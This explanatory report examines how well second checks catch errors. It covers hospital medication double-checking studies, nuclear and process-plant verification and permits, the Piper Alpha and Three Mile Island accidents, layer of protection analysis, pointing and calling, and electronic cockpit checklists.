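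Planted errors could counter the low-prevalence effect by making targets less rare. Airports use software that inserts fake weapons into the X-ray images of some passengers' bags. Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made people readier to report targets later, when targets were rare and there was no feedback. This is better evidence for occasional practice sessions than for scattering a few fakes through a normal shift. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases in simulated breast screening did not improve detection over having two people read each image.

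One difficulty is the number of fakes needed. If 3.5 women in 1,000 have cancer, a clinic would have to add about 49 fake cancer cases for every 1,000 women to raise the rate to 5%. That is 14 fake cancers for every real one, and people in the laboratory still miss many targets when 5% of cases contain one.

Researchers have also falsely told people that they had missed targets. This made people find more real targets, but in a simulated mammography task by Kunar and colleagues, exaggerated reports of misses made participants too ready to report cancer. In a clinic, this method would deceive staff and lead them to recall healthy women for tests.

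Planted errors may be more useful for giving checkers feedback than for changing what they expect. With even a few dozen a year, a supervisor could tell each checker how many they had caught. Checkers who knew they would get this feedback would have the same reason to stay careful as the people in Cymek's experiments.

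## Double-checking medicines in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before one of them gives the dose. The rules often call for an independent check, but in practice nurses nearly always do a primed check, in which one nurse shares information that may influence the other.

### One syringe, two ways of checking it

Suppose a doctor orders morphine for a child at 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, and the chart gives the child's weight as 12 kilograms. The correct dose is 1.2 milligrams. The solution contains 1 milligram per millilitre, so the syringe should hold 1.2 millilitres. The first nurse misreads the weight as 21 kilograms and draws up 2.1 millilitres, nearly twice the correct dose.

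In an independent check, the second nurse reads the order and the weight from the chart, calculates 1.2 millilitres, and only then looks at the syringe. The two answers differ, so both nurses go back to the chart and find the misread weight.

In a primed check, the first nurse holds out the syringe and says, "Can you check this morphine? It's 2.1 milligrams for 21 kilos." The second nurse multiplies 21 by 0.1, sees 2.1 millilitres in the syringe, and signs. The arithmetic is right and the syringe matches it, but the weight is wrong, so the dose is too. The second nurse misses the error because they took the weight from the first nurse instead of the chart.

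*Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) examined policies from 82 English hospital trusts and found that 63% required an independent check, but only 26% gave any detail on how to do a check or why independence matters. One medication safety officer surveyed for the paper suspected that nurses often ask "can you check this morphine?" when they should ask "what is this?"

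Nurses also tend to skip the check that would expose a wrong dose calculation. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a British children's hospital where observers watched 2,000 doses. Nurses double-checked 11 of the 15 steps at least 90% of the time, but they independently checked the dose calculation only 30% of the time.

A double check may miss an error even when it covers the step that went wrong. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, researchers counted 29 errors that staff made before the double check began, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses had discussed the incorrect step without noticing that it was wrong.

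### What observers saw in Sydney

In the most detailed study of ordinary practice, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) had seven trained observers follow 298 nurses on nine wards of a Sydney children's hospital. The nurses gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' notes with the children's charts to find errors.

The hospital required an independent check for 3,563 of the doses, and its policy explained at length what that meant. Nurses completed a second check on 93.5% of those doses, but only 36 doses (1%) had an independent check, while 3,296 (92.5%) had a primed one. The observers classed a check as primed if one nurse gave the other even a single detail, so some of these checks may have been largely independent. The other 231 doses had an incomplete check or none.

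| Doses | Number | Errors per 100 doses |
|---|---|---|
| Check required, two nurses checked | 3,332 | 72 |
| Check required, but incomplete or not done | 231 | 71 |
| Check optional, two nurses checked | 416 | 29 |
| Check optional, but incomplete or not done | 1,161 | 37 |

These rates are high partly because the researchers counted any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except timing errors. There were too few independent checks to analyse separately, so they were combined with primed checks. The study therefore can't show whether independent checks work.

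Where the hospital required a check, errors were about as common in double-checked doses as in the others. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and conditions, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 21% higher, and is wide because only 231 doses were not double-checked. Nurses may also have skipped the check mainly on doses that looked safe, which would hide some of its benefit. The study is therefore good evidence that primed checks miss most errors, but weaker evidence that they catch none.

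Each check also took up an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time. For the whole hospital, the researchers estimated 133 nurse-hours a day, at an annual cost of about 2.7 million Australian dollars. The estimate excludes the time nurses spent looking for a colleague.

### Why voluntary checks went with fewer errors

Hospital policy let nurses decide whether to get a second check for 1,577 doses, mostly of lower-risk medicines such as creams and vitamins. They asked for one on about a quarter of these doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower when they did (95% confidence interval 5% to 46%). Only seven of the checks were independent, so independence can't explain the difference. There were 17 wrong-dose errors per 100 doses with a second check and 29 per 100 without one, but other errors were slightly more common among the checked doses.

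One possible explanation is that a nurse who asks for help usually has a particular doubt, so the colleague has a specific question to answer. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask, which fits this explanation.

But the nurses who chose to check may have been less likely to make errors even without a check. They asked for checks more often when they were not multitasking, and after six in the evening, when wards may be quieter. Westbrook and colleagues adjusted for both conditions but could not adjust for how careful each nurse was. If nurses mostly asked for checks on difficult doses, however, the true benefit would be larger than the figures suggest. Researchers would have to assign checks at random to find out how large it is.

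### Older trials, and two reviews

In the classic randomised comparison, from 1992, Kruse and colleagues assigned three Australian geriatric wards to different checking schedules. One ward switched from double to single checking, another switched from single to double, and the third double-checked throughout as a control. Across 129,234 doses that patients swallowed, inhaled or had applied to the skin, the researchers recorded 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses when two nurses checked and 2.98 when one did.

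That is a 29% reduction, but it amounts to one fewer recorded error in about 1,160 doses. Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018) note in *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* that Kruse's team itself questioned whether the reduction mattered clinically. A small study on a geriatric ward estimated that single checking would save 17 hours per 1,000 doses. On these figures, preventing each error would take about 20 hours of nursing time. The true figure is probably lower, because Kruse's team relied on charts and incident reports, which miss most errors. The Sydney observers, who used a broader definition, found more than a hundred times as many errors per dose.

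*Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012) concluded that the evidence could neither support nor refute double-checking. Only three of the 16 articles it reviewed reported numbers, and only one of those was a randomised trial in a hospital. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies with numbers, but still found not enough evidence to show a benefit. Three of the studies were of good quality, and one of those measured only whether nurses did the check.

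A Finnish study of 1,058 observed doses found that the odds of an error were 56% lower after a double check. The study was not randomised, so the difference may partly reflect which doses nurses double-checked. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) tested 43 pairs of nurses in a simulation that included a vial of the wrong drug and an incorrect dose. All the double-checking pairs noticed the wrong drug, compared with 54% of the single-checking group. Only 33% of the double-checking pairs noticed the wrong dose, compared with 9% of the single-checking group.

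Koyama and colleagues counted this trial as showing no association, which seems too harsh. The wrong-drug result is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few pairs. They also object, more convincingly, that the double-checking group handled insulin while the other group handled a sedative, and nurses may be more careful with insulin. In some pairs, the second nurse wrongly reassured a first nurse who had raised a concern.

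A third randomised trial, of 5,238 insulin injections, had a worse flaw because it counted errors differently in each group. Nurses in the double-checking group reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers looked for the other group's errors in the records. Although this favoured double checking, it did not clearly reduce errors once the analysis accounted for some nurses giving many injections.

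### A trial of truly independent checks

In *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues compared the two methods, which they could not do by observation in Sydney. They had 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepare and give medicines in simulations with planted errors. Each nurse worked both alone and in an independent pair, in random order.

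Pairs of nurses found 77.7% of the errors, compared with 66.3% for single nurses. After adjustment, the improvement was 11%, and checking in pairs took about five extra minutes per set of medicines.

Pairs of nurses caught fewer errors than they would have if their misses were independent. Single nurses missed about 34% of errors, so independent pairs would have missed about 11%, but the actual pairs missed 22%. In the equation that engineers use, this gives a dependence of roughly 49%, close to the "high" level in the nuclear handbook. Loafing explains part of this. Early-career nurses found 26% more errors when they worked alone than when they were the first checker in a pair.

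Only experienced nurses gained from working in pairs. Their detection rate rose from 63.2% alone to 82.5% together. Among nurses with less than five years' experience, the rate was 73.0% alone and 67.0% together, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison by experience was a secondary analysis, so it needs repeating before hospitals base rules on it.

### Getting nurses to do the check

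Zhao and colleagues reviewed ten studies of what makes nurses skip or shorten a double check. The main obstacles were interruptions, a heavy workload, crowded medicine rooms, and having no second nurse nearby. In one survey of 48 children's nurses in Britain, 85% named interruptions, 83% staff shortages and workload, and 65% the lack of a second nurse. Junior nurses also hesitated to ask a senior colleague for fear of seeming to question that person's skill.

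Four further studies tested ways to improve compliance.

| Hospital | What it introduced | How researchers measured checks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rehabilitation units | Stickers for the second nurse to sign, training, posters | Patient records | 35% | 72% |
| US children's imaging service | Check added to the pause before a procedure, regular feedback | Staff reports | 0% | 90% |
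| Chinese teaching hospital | Standard procedure, barcode tracking, audits | Records and inspections | Not reported | 100% |
| Malaysian neonatal unit | Lectures, posters, feedback, written procedure | Covert observation | 79.3% | 4.7% |

The three apparent successes depended at least partly on records or on what staff reported. The operating-room videos from Copenhagen showed that ticked boxes can greatly overstate what people do. A signed sticker also can't show whether the second nurse redid the calculation. In the Malaysian unit, where nurses did not know anyone was watching, double-checking of calculations almost disappeared, although several other steps improved. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of finding a free colleague, which posters and lectures can't fix.

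The imaging service's success is the most convincing, because its staff also caught four wrongly programmed pumps before the drugs reached patients. The service added the check to a pause when colleagues were already together, so nobody had to find a second person.

A Hong Kong emergency department tried appointing its checkers in advance. Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Barriers and Facilitators for Medication Safety in Emergency Care* that checkers must have special training and at least five years' experience in the department. This fits the finding that experienced nurses gain most from independent checks. But staff said that checkers were hard to find at night and that the guidelines did not always make clear which drugs needed a check.

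### Which checks to keep

English hospitals still require many double checks. All 82 policies that Halligan and colleagues read required them for at least some controlled drugs, such as opioids, and 78% required them for every medicine given to a child. The researchers suggest that the lists of drugs needing a double check grow because a hospital adds a drug after each local error.

There are reasons to keep a long list of drugs that require double-checking. Hospitals also double-check controlled drugs to prevent theft, and the second nurse serves as a witness even if the first has told them what to expect. A second nurse might also prevent a catastrophic overdose so rare that no existing study was large enough to detect the benefit. In the Swiss survey by Schwappach and colleagues, 95% of 274 cancer nurses found it reassuring that a colleague would check dangerous drugs they had prepared.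 However, 28% said that checks were often superficial, and 45% said that two people sometimes made the same mistake.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) recommends independent checks only for a few of the most dangerous drugs and tasks, not for all children or even all high-risk drugs, because nurses with fewer checks to do have more time to do each one properly. This reasoning is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. An Italian survey, *Medical error in neonatal units*, appears to contradict it. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that checked everything. But units that did no such checks were not clearly worse than those that checked everything, so the pattern may come from differences in how units report errors.

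ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, a reply to Koyama's review, argues that all seven studies that tested effectiveness found fewer errors with double checks. This overstates the evidence. One of the seven recorded four errors in seven months with double checking and five in seven months without it. In another, 9 of 10 errors under double checking reached patients, compared with 16 of 23 under single checking.

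In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) argues that hospitals should end mandatory double checks and let nurses decide when they need a colleague, because the checks delay urgent drugs and take nurses away from patients who may be getting worse. Westbrook reports that nurses in the simulation trial were 10% less likely to detect errors when working in pairs. That figure presumably describes each nurse's own performance, because the pairs together found more errors than single nurses did. The article reports this gain for experienced nurses but not overall. Its argument about feasibility is stronger, since nurses in the trial overwhelmingly said they could not do independent checks on a busy ward.

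Some hospitals have already replaced double checks with single checks. *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (Children's Hospital Association, 2021) describes a children's hospital in Michigan that completed at least four projects to get nurses to follow the double-check rule before it turned to single checks. In 2024 Konwinski and colleagues published results from a 24-bed American children's intensive care unit, evidently at the same hospital. Their study covered 37,968 high-risk doses over 40 months and found no significant change in reported drug errors, deaths or length of stay after the switch to single checks. A double check took 9.7 minutes on average, and a single check took 1.9. The share of nurses who favoured single checking rose from 59% to 94%.

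Chua, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Medication Safety*, describe a similar change at a cancer centre in Singapore, where staff feared that the check had become a ritual. Reported errors fell from between six and eight a year to four.

These results are reassuring, but both hospitals relied on reported errors. A second nurse who no longer checks a dose can't report what was wrong with it, so reports could fall even if more errors reached patients. Koyama and colleagues cite estimates that only 1% to 4% of drug administration errors cause harm, so deaths are not a sensitive measure either.

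Current evidence gives hospitals good reason to drop routine primed checks on low-risk drugs, as long as nurses can still ask for help. The case for dropping independent checks on the most dangerous drugs is much weaker, because the only trial designed to compare independent checks with single checks found that the independent checks caught more errors.

An English programme is preparing for a better test, a randomised trial. Fylan, Lawton and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)*, plan to make single checks the default in six hospital services, excluding cancer care. Observers will record how nurses give medicines before and after the change, but this preparatory study has no comparison group. New and temporary nurses will be encouraged to ask a colleague about specific difficulties, such as a complex calculation. Halligan (2025), in *Single and Safe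 Intervention for MEDication administration (SaSI-MEDs)*, warns that nurses who are newly qualified, trained abroad or from ethnic minorities may be more anxious about losing the second check, since some of them face harsher discipline after an error. The plan therefore requires hospital leaders to promise not to blame a nurse if something goes wrong.

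## Verification and sign-off in nuclear and process plants

Nuclear and chemical plants also use second checks, often on something as simple as whether a valve is open. A wrong dose reaches the patient within minutes, but a valve wrongly left shut on a backup cooling line may do no harm until the cooling is needed. The delay gives a second person time to find the error, but if nobody checks, it may go unnoticed until then.

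### Four checks on one valve

The US Department of Energy, which is responsible for nuclear sites and research reactors, defined four kinds of check in a 2009 handbook on human performance. *Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018) quotes the definitions. Suppose an operator has to open pump B's cooling-water valve after a repair, and an identical valve for pump A is next to it.

Before opening a valve, an operator doing a self-check stops, compares the valve's label with the procedure, and thinks about what should happen when it opens. The operator then opens the valve and looks for that result. In a peer check, a colleague who knows the job stands alongside, and both identify the valve and agree it is the right one before the operator touches it.

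Concurrent verification also puts two people together at the valve, but it is more formal, and plants use it where a wrong setting would cause harm. Each person separately confirms the valve's state before, during and after the change. In independent verification, another operator who did not watch the work goes to the valve later and confirms its position.

| Check | Effect on an error | How it could fail on pump B's valve |
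|---|---|---|
| Self-check | Can prevent it | Operator is convinced that the job is on pump A |
| Peer check | Can prevent it | Colleague follows the operator to the wrong valve |
| Concurrent verification | Can prevent it | Both people accept the same misreading of the label |
| Independent verification | Can only reveal it | Pump overheats before the verifier arrives |

Watson and Sides found that people confuse checks that prevent errors with checks that reveal them. The difference matters because revealing an error helps only if there is still time to correct it.

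Independent verification also takes technique. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1993) warns that the height of a valve's stem is not a reliable sign of its position. The verifier should try to turn the valve slightly towards closed. If it moves, it was open, and the verifier turns it back. If it doesn't move, it was closed. The verifier should never test a closed valve by opening it, because even a slight opening can release hazardous material into the pipe beyond.

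A verifier who thinks a valve is in the wrong position must leave it alone and call a supervisor, because the verifier may be mistaken. This rule addresses one of Sagan's objections to adding people, that a second checker might change a correct setting to a wrong one.

Some work can't be usefully verified afterwards. Operators often set a partly open valve by closing it and counting a number of turns back. A verifier who repeated this would replace the original setting with a new one, which would also need checking. Bolts on a cover may need tightening in a fixed order, but the finished cover doesn't show what order the mechanic used. With other work, a mistake such as connecting a temporary wire to the wrong terminal can shut down vital equipment at once. The Department recommends concurrent verification for all of these.

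### Standing apart, but reading the same drawing

A check can prevent an error only if two people work side by side, but this is also when one is most likely to influence the other, as the Department acknowledges. A verifier who watches an operator read the procedure, check the label and turn the valve will naturally assume that the operator did it correctly. Separating the two people in time and distance removes that influence, but the verifier can then find an error only after it has been made.

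A verifier who works separately can still repeat the first person's error if both rely on the same information. When workers tag equipment so that nobody will operate it, the Department wants the verifier to identify each component from the same procedures, drawings and labels that the first person used. This will catch a misread label but not a wrong drawing. Watson and Sides recommend different sources of information where a check must be independent, which is better advice when a second source exists.

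The Department partly addresses the problem by asking verifiers to use more than one method, such as turning the valve and reading the flow. Instrument readings can also be misleading. Voltage on a circuit doesn't prove that a particular breaker is closed if the circuit has another supply, and running a pump in a test loop doesn't prove that the valves on its main route are open.

Before starting a reactor, staff estimate how far they must withdraw the control rods for the nuclear reaction to sustain itself. In at least two incidents, nobody noticed an error in this estimate until the start-up was under way. The Department then ordered every reactor site to do the calculation twice, independently. If a computer does the arithmetic, two people must still work out the inputs separately, because a wrong input used twice would give the same wrong answer.

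The Department does not want staff to verify everything. They can skip a component if its position makes no difference to the system, or if an alarm would immediately show that the position was wrong. If a check would expose the verifier to a significant dose of radiation, they should use another method.

The guide supports these practices mainly by reasoning that any operator can err, but two are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. It also says that industry experience shows fewer unintended shutdowns and similar events with verification, but it gives no figures. Managers also cannot assume that staff keep the checks separate in practice. A later U.S. Department of Energy handbook (2014) tells assessors to look at whether staff "truly" perform these verifications independently.

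### Permits and locks

The people who repair a pump are usually not the people who run it, so plants coordinate the two groups with a permit to work, a document that authorises a particular job on particular equipment for a limited time. Someone from operations makes the equipment safe, lists the precautions and signs. The person in charge of the job signs to accept those conditions, and signs again when the work is finished. Operations then inspects the job and closes the permit before anyone restarts the equipment.

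In this layered review, maintenance signs to confirm that the work is complete, and operations signs to confirm that the equipment is fit to run. If the person from operations signs without visiting the job, they are only repeating what the maintenance person said.

Lockout adds a physical barrier. Before mechanics open a pump, someone switches off its circuit breaker, closes the valves on either side and locks the breaker and valves in position, with a tag giving the reason. A lock works like an interlock while it is on, but a tag alone depends on people reading and obeying it.

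The Department of Energy calls for independent verification whenever staff install a lockout. The verifier has to confirm a tagged valve's position without touching it, because the rule against moving tagged equipment also applies to checkers. The Department calls for another verification when the equipment returns to service, since mechanics may have moved things inside the locked area. By then the lock is off and can't protect against errors from those changes.

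### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea about 110 miles from Aberdeen. Of the 226 people on board, 165 died, as did two rescuers. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005) summarizes the findings of the public inquiry led by the Scottish judge Lord Cullen. Little physical evidence survived, so the inquiry relied on witnesses to establish the most likely sequence of events.

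The platform had two pumps for condensate, a flammable mixture of light hydrocarbons such as propane. Pump A was out of service for repair under one permit. A crew working under a second permit had removed the pump's relief valve for testing and loosely fitted a blank plate over the open pipe. The crew had not put the valve back by the end of the shift and decided to finish the next day instead of working overtime. Their supervisor suspended the permit and returned it to the control room without telling the operations staff the status of the job.

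At the shift handover, the outgoing staff mentioned the pump repair but not the missing valve. No one had recorded the missing valve in the control room log or the maintenance log. The two permits did not refer to each other, and staff had probably filed one in the control room and the other in the safety office.

Later that evening pump B stopped, and production depended on getting pump A running. The control room staff knew only about the permit for the repair. They returned pump A to service, and condensate leaked from the plate and ignited. Looking around the pump would probably not have prevented the fire, because the plate was hard to see from there.

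Each group had done its own paperwork to its own satisfaction, but nobody had connected the two jobs. If the relief valve crew had put their own lock on the pump's power supply, the operators would have had to find out whose it was before starting the pump.

The permit system was also working poorly before that night. People often left out signatures and gas test results. Operations staff often suspended or closed permits without inspecting the job, and supervisors left permits on the control room desk instead of handing them over in person. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Fire and fury*, Lord Cullen said in 2013 that the platform had no clear procedure for shift handovers and that staff had "habitually and frequently" departed from the permit system. He also called the system itself inadequate, so better compliance alone might not have prevented the accident.

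A survivor named Rae explained to a National Academies workshop how the signatures could be missing. Rae sometimes went to the control room for an operator's signature on an electrical isolation permit, found nobody there to sign, and went for coffee until someone came back. Rae did not know that crews were working on the relief valves. In other years the company had shut down the platform for three to six weeks in summer to do that work, but in 1988 it kept producing. The crews therefore depended on permits to protect them from a hazard that a shutdown would have removed.

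The lead safety operator's monitoring of the permit system was another layer of review that should have caught these problems. The operator reported nothing wrong, and managers took this as proof that the system worked. They never reviewed it independently, even though a senior maintenance technician had raised concerns at a head office meeting earlier that year and the company had pleaded guilty in a case about a worker's death in which a permit failure played a part.

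### Three Mile Island

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania began at 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. The steam generators need water to carry heat away from the reactor, so three emergency pumps started automatically. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator noted that they were running. But a closed valve on each of the two emergency lines kept the water from reaching the steam generators.

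These valves were supposed to be open except during one routine test of the emergency pumps. Staff had closed them for that test two days earlier. Most likely, either nobody reopened them, in which case the test disabled the safety system it was meant to check, or somebody reopened them and they were later closed by mistake. The mistaken closure could have been made in the control room during the first moments of the accident or from controls elsewhere.

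Several defences should have exposed the closed valves. Each valve had a control-room light showing it was shut, but a maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that staff did not systematically check the state of the plant and its valve positions at shift changes. If the valves had been shut since the test, such a check would have given each new shift a chance to find them closed.

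Eight minutes into the accident, somebody realised that the steam generators were getting no emergency water. An operator checked the valves that open automatically when the pumps reach full speed and found them open. He then checked the pair that should always be open, found them closed and opened them. He would have assumed they were open if he had not known that water was missing.

The eight-minute delay had no significant effect on the outcome, though it added to the confusion. The more serious failure was in another valve, a relief valve that had opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. The light on the control panel showed only that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, but the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. Cooling water drained through the valve for more than two hours, and the reactor core overheated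 and was badly damaged.

A thermometer on the drain pipe provided separate evidence that the valve was open. Plant procedure called for closing a backup valve if the pipe temperature rose above 130°F. The relief valve or one near it had been leaking slightly for some time, and the shift supervisor remembered earlier readings of about 200°F. That morning the supervisor noticed a reading of around 230°F and attributed it to heat left over from the valve's brief opening. Recorded temperatures reached 285°F. Because staff had already been running the plant above the limit, a reading over 130°F no longer helped them recognize an open valve.

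Accounts differ on what finally led the crew to close the backup valve at 6:22 a.m. A representative of the reactor's manufacturer recalled asking about it by telephone. One operator testified at one point that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it, and at another that the crew could think of nothing else to try. The first two accounts fit the idea that a newcomer is less likely to share a crew's misunderstanding, but the evidence is weak because the testimony conflicts.

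### A British nuclear site

Watson and Sides, two human factors consultants, helped a British nuclear operator with a periodic safety review that covered its human checks. They found that two-person checks had become habitual. Staff paid them little attention and rarely properly assessed what the other person had done. Some relied on a colleague to notice any error, and some were reluctant to raise a concern with someone more senior. Time pressure led people to overlook small differences or skip a check.

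This casual attitude had spread to independent verification, which the site used for safety-critical work. Requiring a second signature on unimportant jobs may therefore weaken the checks on safety-critical work.

Staff also differed widely in how they understood the terms, and the written procedures were inconsistent. Such confusion is understandable, because the glossary of the Department of Energy's 1993 guide defines independent verification as a check by "a separate qualified person". The body of the guide treats separation in time and distance as the best way to achieve independence, but the glossary definition mentions neither. Someone who learned only that definition could stand beside the operator and honestly sign as an independent verifier.

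Watson and Sides give the example of two pairs of operators who must confirm that it is safe to move hazardous material. In one pair, each person does all the checks alone at a different time, which is more independent than the procedure requires. In the other pair, one person does the checks while the other watches. Both pairs depart from the procedure, but only the second makes the check less reliable. Managers who see only the completed forms can't tell which way the checks were done.

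The findings match what has been seen in psychology experiments on shared checks and in hospitals. But Watson and Sides don't report how many people they spoke to or how many checks failed. They write in one place that checks were involved in a large share of the site's human failures, and in another that a large share of checks were subject to human failure, which is a different claim. The first would be unsurprising even if the checks worked well, because any error that gets past a check also counts as a failure of the check.

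They also looked for evidence that the nuclear industry's checking tools are as reliable as plants need, and found none. The tools may never have been tested properly, so this does not show that they fail, but plants have little basis for claiming a particular level of reliability from a peer check. The consultants offer their own framework for designing better checks but give no before-and-after results for it.

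### Seven checks of the same thing

Watson and Sides report that organisations often add a check as a "knee-jerk" reaction to an accident, without considering how the check might fail. A new check takes the procedure writer little effort and shows that somebody acted. Airline checklists and hospitals' lists of drugs that need a double check tend to grow in the same way.

The consultancy Human Reliability's *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks* describes a plant where an error got past two people, so managers kept adding checkers until seven people were checking the same item. The story is second-hand, and its teller admits that the number may have grown with retelling. It still illustrates the risk of social loafing well, because all seven checked together.

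At a chemical plant where operators load drums and powders into a reactor, the wrong ingredient could start an uncontrolled reaction. Consultants from Human Reliability moved a second check from the end of the preparation to the middle, so that the checker took part in the work instead of arriving only to sign. Printed documents replaced handwritten notes, and operators had two pieces of information to compare for each product.

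The consultants also favour checks that a person can't complete without handling the item, such as copying a unique number from every drum or removing a tag from each. A tag left on a drum shows that someone missed it, whereas initials at the bottom of a page don't show whether every drum was checked. The consultants gained a clearer view of what each check was for, but they give no error rates from before and after the changes. They also quote a warning that such systems take effort to maintain and can introduce new errors.

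### How much credit a person gets

Process companies use layer of protection analysis, which discourages them from counting every added check as another defence. Engineers estimate how often something will start to go wrong, multiply that by the chance that each protective layer fails when needed, and compare the result with the risk the company is willing to accept.

Suppose that a storage tank starts to overfill once in ten years. An alarm should prompt an operator to stop the flow, and if that fails, an automatic device should shut the inlet. If the operator fails one time in ten and the device one time in 100, the tank will overflow once in 10,000 years:

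0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

Engineers usually assume that a person responding to an alarm will fail one time in ten. Like many of the error probabilities used in nuclear plants, this figure is more a convention than a measurement. Engineers accept it only if the alarm is clear, the operator has written instructions and training, and there is enough time to notice the alarm, decide what to do and do it. The alarms at Three Mile Island would probably not have met the first condition. A supervisor there testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit, and more than 100 went off within minutes of the accident starting.

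The method also requires each layer to be independent of the original fault and of the other layers. If a stuck level gauge causes the overfill, and the alarm and the automatic device both rely on that gauge, neither will work. The tank will then overflow once in ten years, a thousand times more often than calculated. An operator who caused the problem by misjudging the level normally gets no credit for correcting it, and two operators who respond to the same alarm in the same control room usually get one credit between them.

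The 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, showed the danger of relying on shared equipment. A petrol tank's gauge stuck during filling, so the alarms that relied on it did not sound. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but it did not work because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the right position. The tank overflowed, and the petrol vapour exploded.

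Engineers doing this analysis generally give no separate credit for training, written procedures or permits, because these only make the other layers more dependable. Adding another signature would therefore not change the result. The rule is sensible, but it depends on people judging honestly whether the layers are independent, and those people often want the plant to pass.

### Pointing and calling

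Japanese railway workers use a self-check called pointing and calling. A driver approaching a signal points at it and says its state aloud, for example "signal green". Pointing directs the eyes to the object, and speaking makes it harder to act on habit alone. The practice has spread to Japanese factories and other industrial sites.

In 1994, Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute tested the method with a simple task in which people had to press the correct button.

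| What people did before pressing | Wrong presses per 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 2.38 |
| Pointed | 1.5 |
| Called out | 1.0 |
| Pointed and called out | 0.38 |

Pointing and calling together cut errors by 84%, a large effect for a method that costs almost nothing. One of the first officers Berman watched already did much the same. Part of the benefit may come from the short delay, in which case pausing alone would achieve some of it.

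The figure probably overstates what a plant would gain. Pressing the wrong button is a slip, and the task gives little evidence about errors that begin with a wrong belief. An operator who wrongly thinks the job is on pump A will point at pump A's valve and read out its label correctly. Pointing could not have revealed the missing relief valve on Piper Alpha, because nobody restarting the pump knew to look for it. The experiment was also new to the participants. After years of practice, workers can make the gesture and say the words without paying attention, as the Delta crew at Dallas did with the flaps item.

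Since 1996, New York subway conductors have had to point at a striped board on the platform before opening the doors. The board is opposite the conductor only if the train has stopped in the right place. The subway's operator has said that the number of wrongly positioned trains fell by 57% within two years. That is a before-and-after figure, so other changes may have contributed. The design does have an advantage over a purely spoken check, because a conductor who can't see the board has nothing to point at.

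## Machines that check people, and people who check AI

Machines can do some of the checking that organisations would otherwise give to a second person. A sensor can confirm that an aircraft's flaps are out, and a barcode scanner can confirm that a drug matches the patient's prescription. Boredom and rank don't affect these devices, but each measures only a small part of the task. People who have one also tend to rely on its output, or on the absence of an alarm, instead of checking for themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. The problem matters more now that AI systems check work that needs judgement, such as reading mammograms, and people approve a growing volume of work done by AI.

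### Electronic checklists

*Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists* (Boorman, 2001) describes the checklist that Boeing 777 pilots use on a cockpit screen, with a paper copy as a backup. The screen shows the next list in the normal sequence, with a box around the first unfinished item. The aircraft senses the position of many switches and levers, and their checklist items turn green only when the setting is right. A pilot has to confirm the rest, such as whether the crew has held a proper briefing, which no sensor can detect. The screen shows "checklist complete" only when every item is done.

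An electronic checklist removes several weaknesses of paper. If a radio call interrupts the crew, the checklist keeps their place. If the flaps are up, a pilot can't complete the item by saying "fifteen, fifteen, green light". In an emergency, the system queues the list that matches the alert and moves any steps for later in the flight onto the approach or landing list. But a screen usually shows far fewer lines than a page, and Burian warns that even a list that is short on paper can fill several screens.

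The 777's electronic checklist could not protect a crew that never opened it before take-off. But Boorman thinks it would very probably have prevented the crash of Northwest flight 255. When the first officer went through the before-take-off items, the screen would have shown the unfinished taxi list instead, with the flaps item still open. This argument is convincing, provided the first officer would have looked at the screen.

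To estimate the wider benefit, two Boeing employees examined 81 accidents to two-pilot airliners between 1978 and 2001. For each accident, they judged how likely it was that the crew had made a checklist error and, if the crew had, how likely an electronic checklist would have been to prevent the accident. They multiplied the two probabilities and added up the results, which gave an estimated 8.3 accidents prevented by a list with no connection to the aircraft's systems, 15.2 by the 777's list, and 19.5 by a version that would also alert crews who had not finished the list before take-off or landing.

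Boorman acknowledges that the two analysts were not impartial and that nobody had tested their probabilities by experiment. The analysts also counted the accidents the checklist might prevent without subtracting any it might cause. The comparison between designs is more useful than the totals, since it suggests much of the benefit comes from the sensors and alerts.

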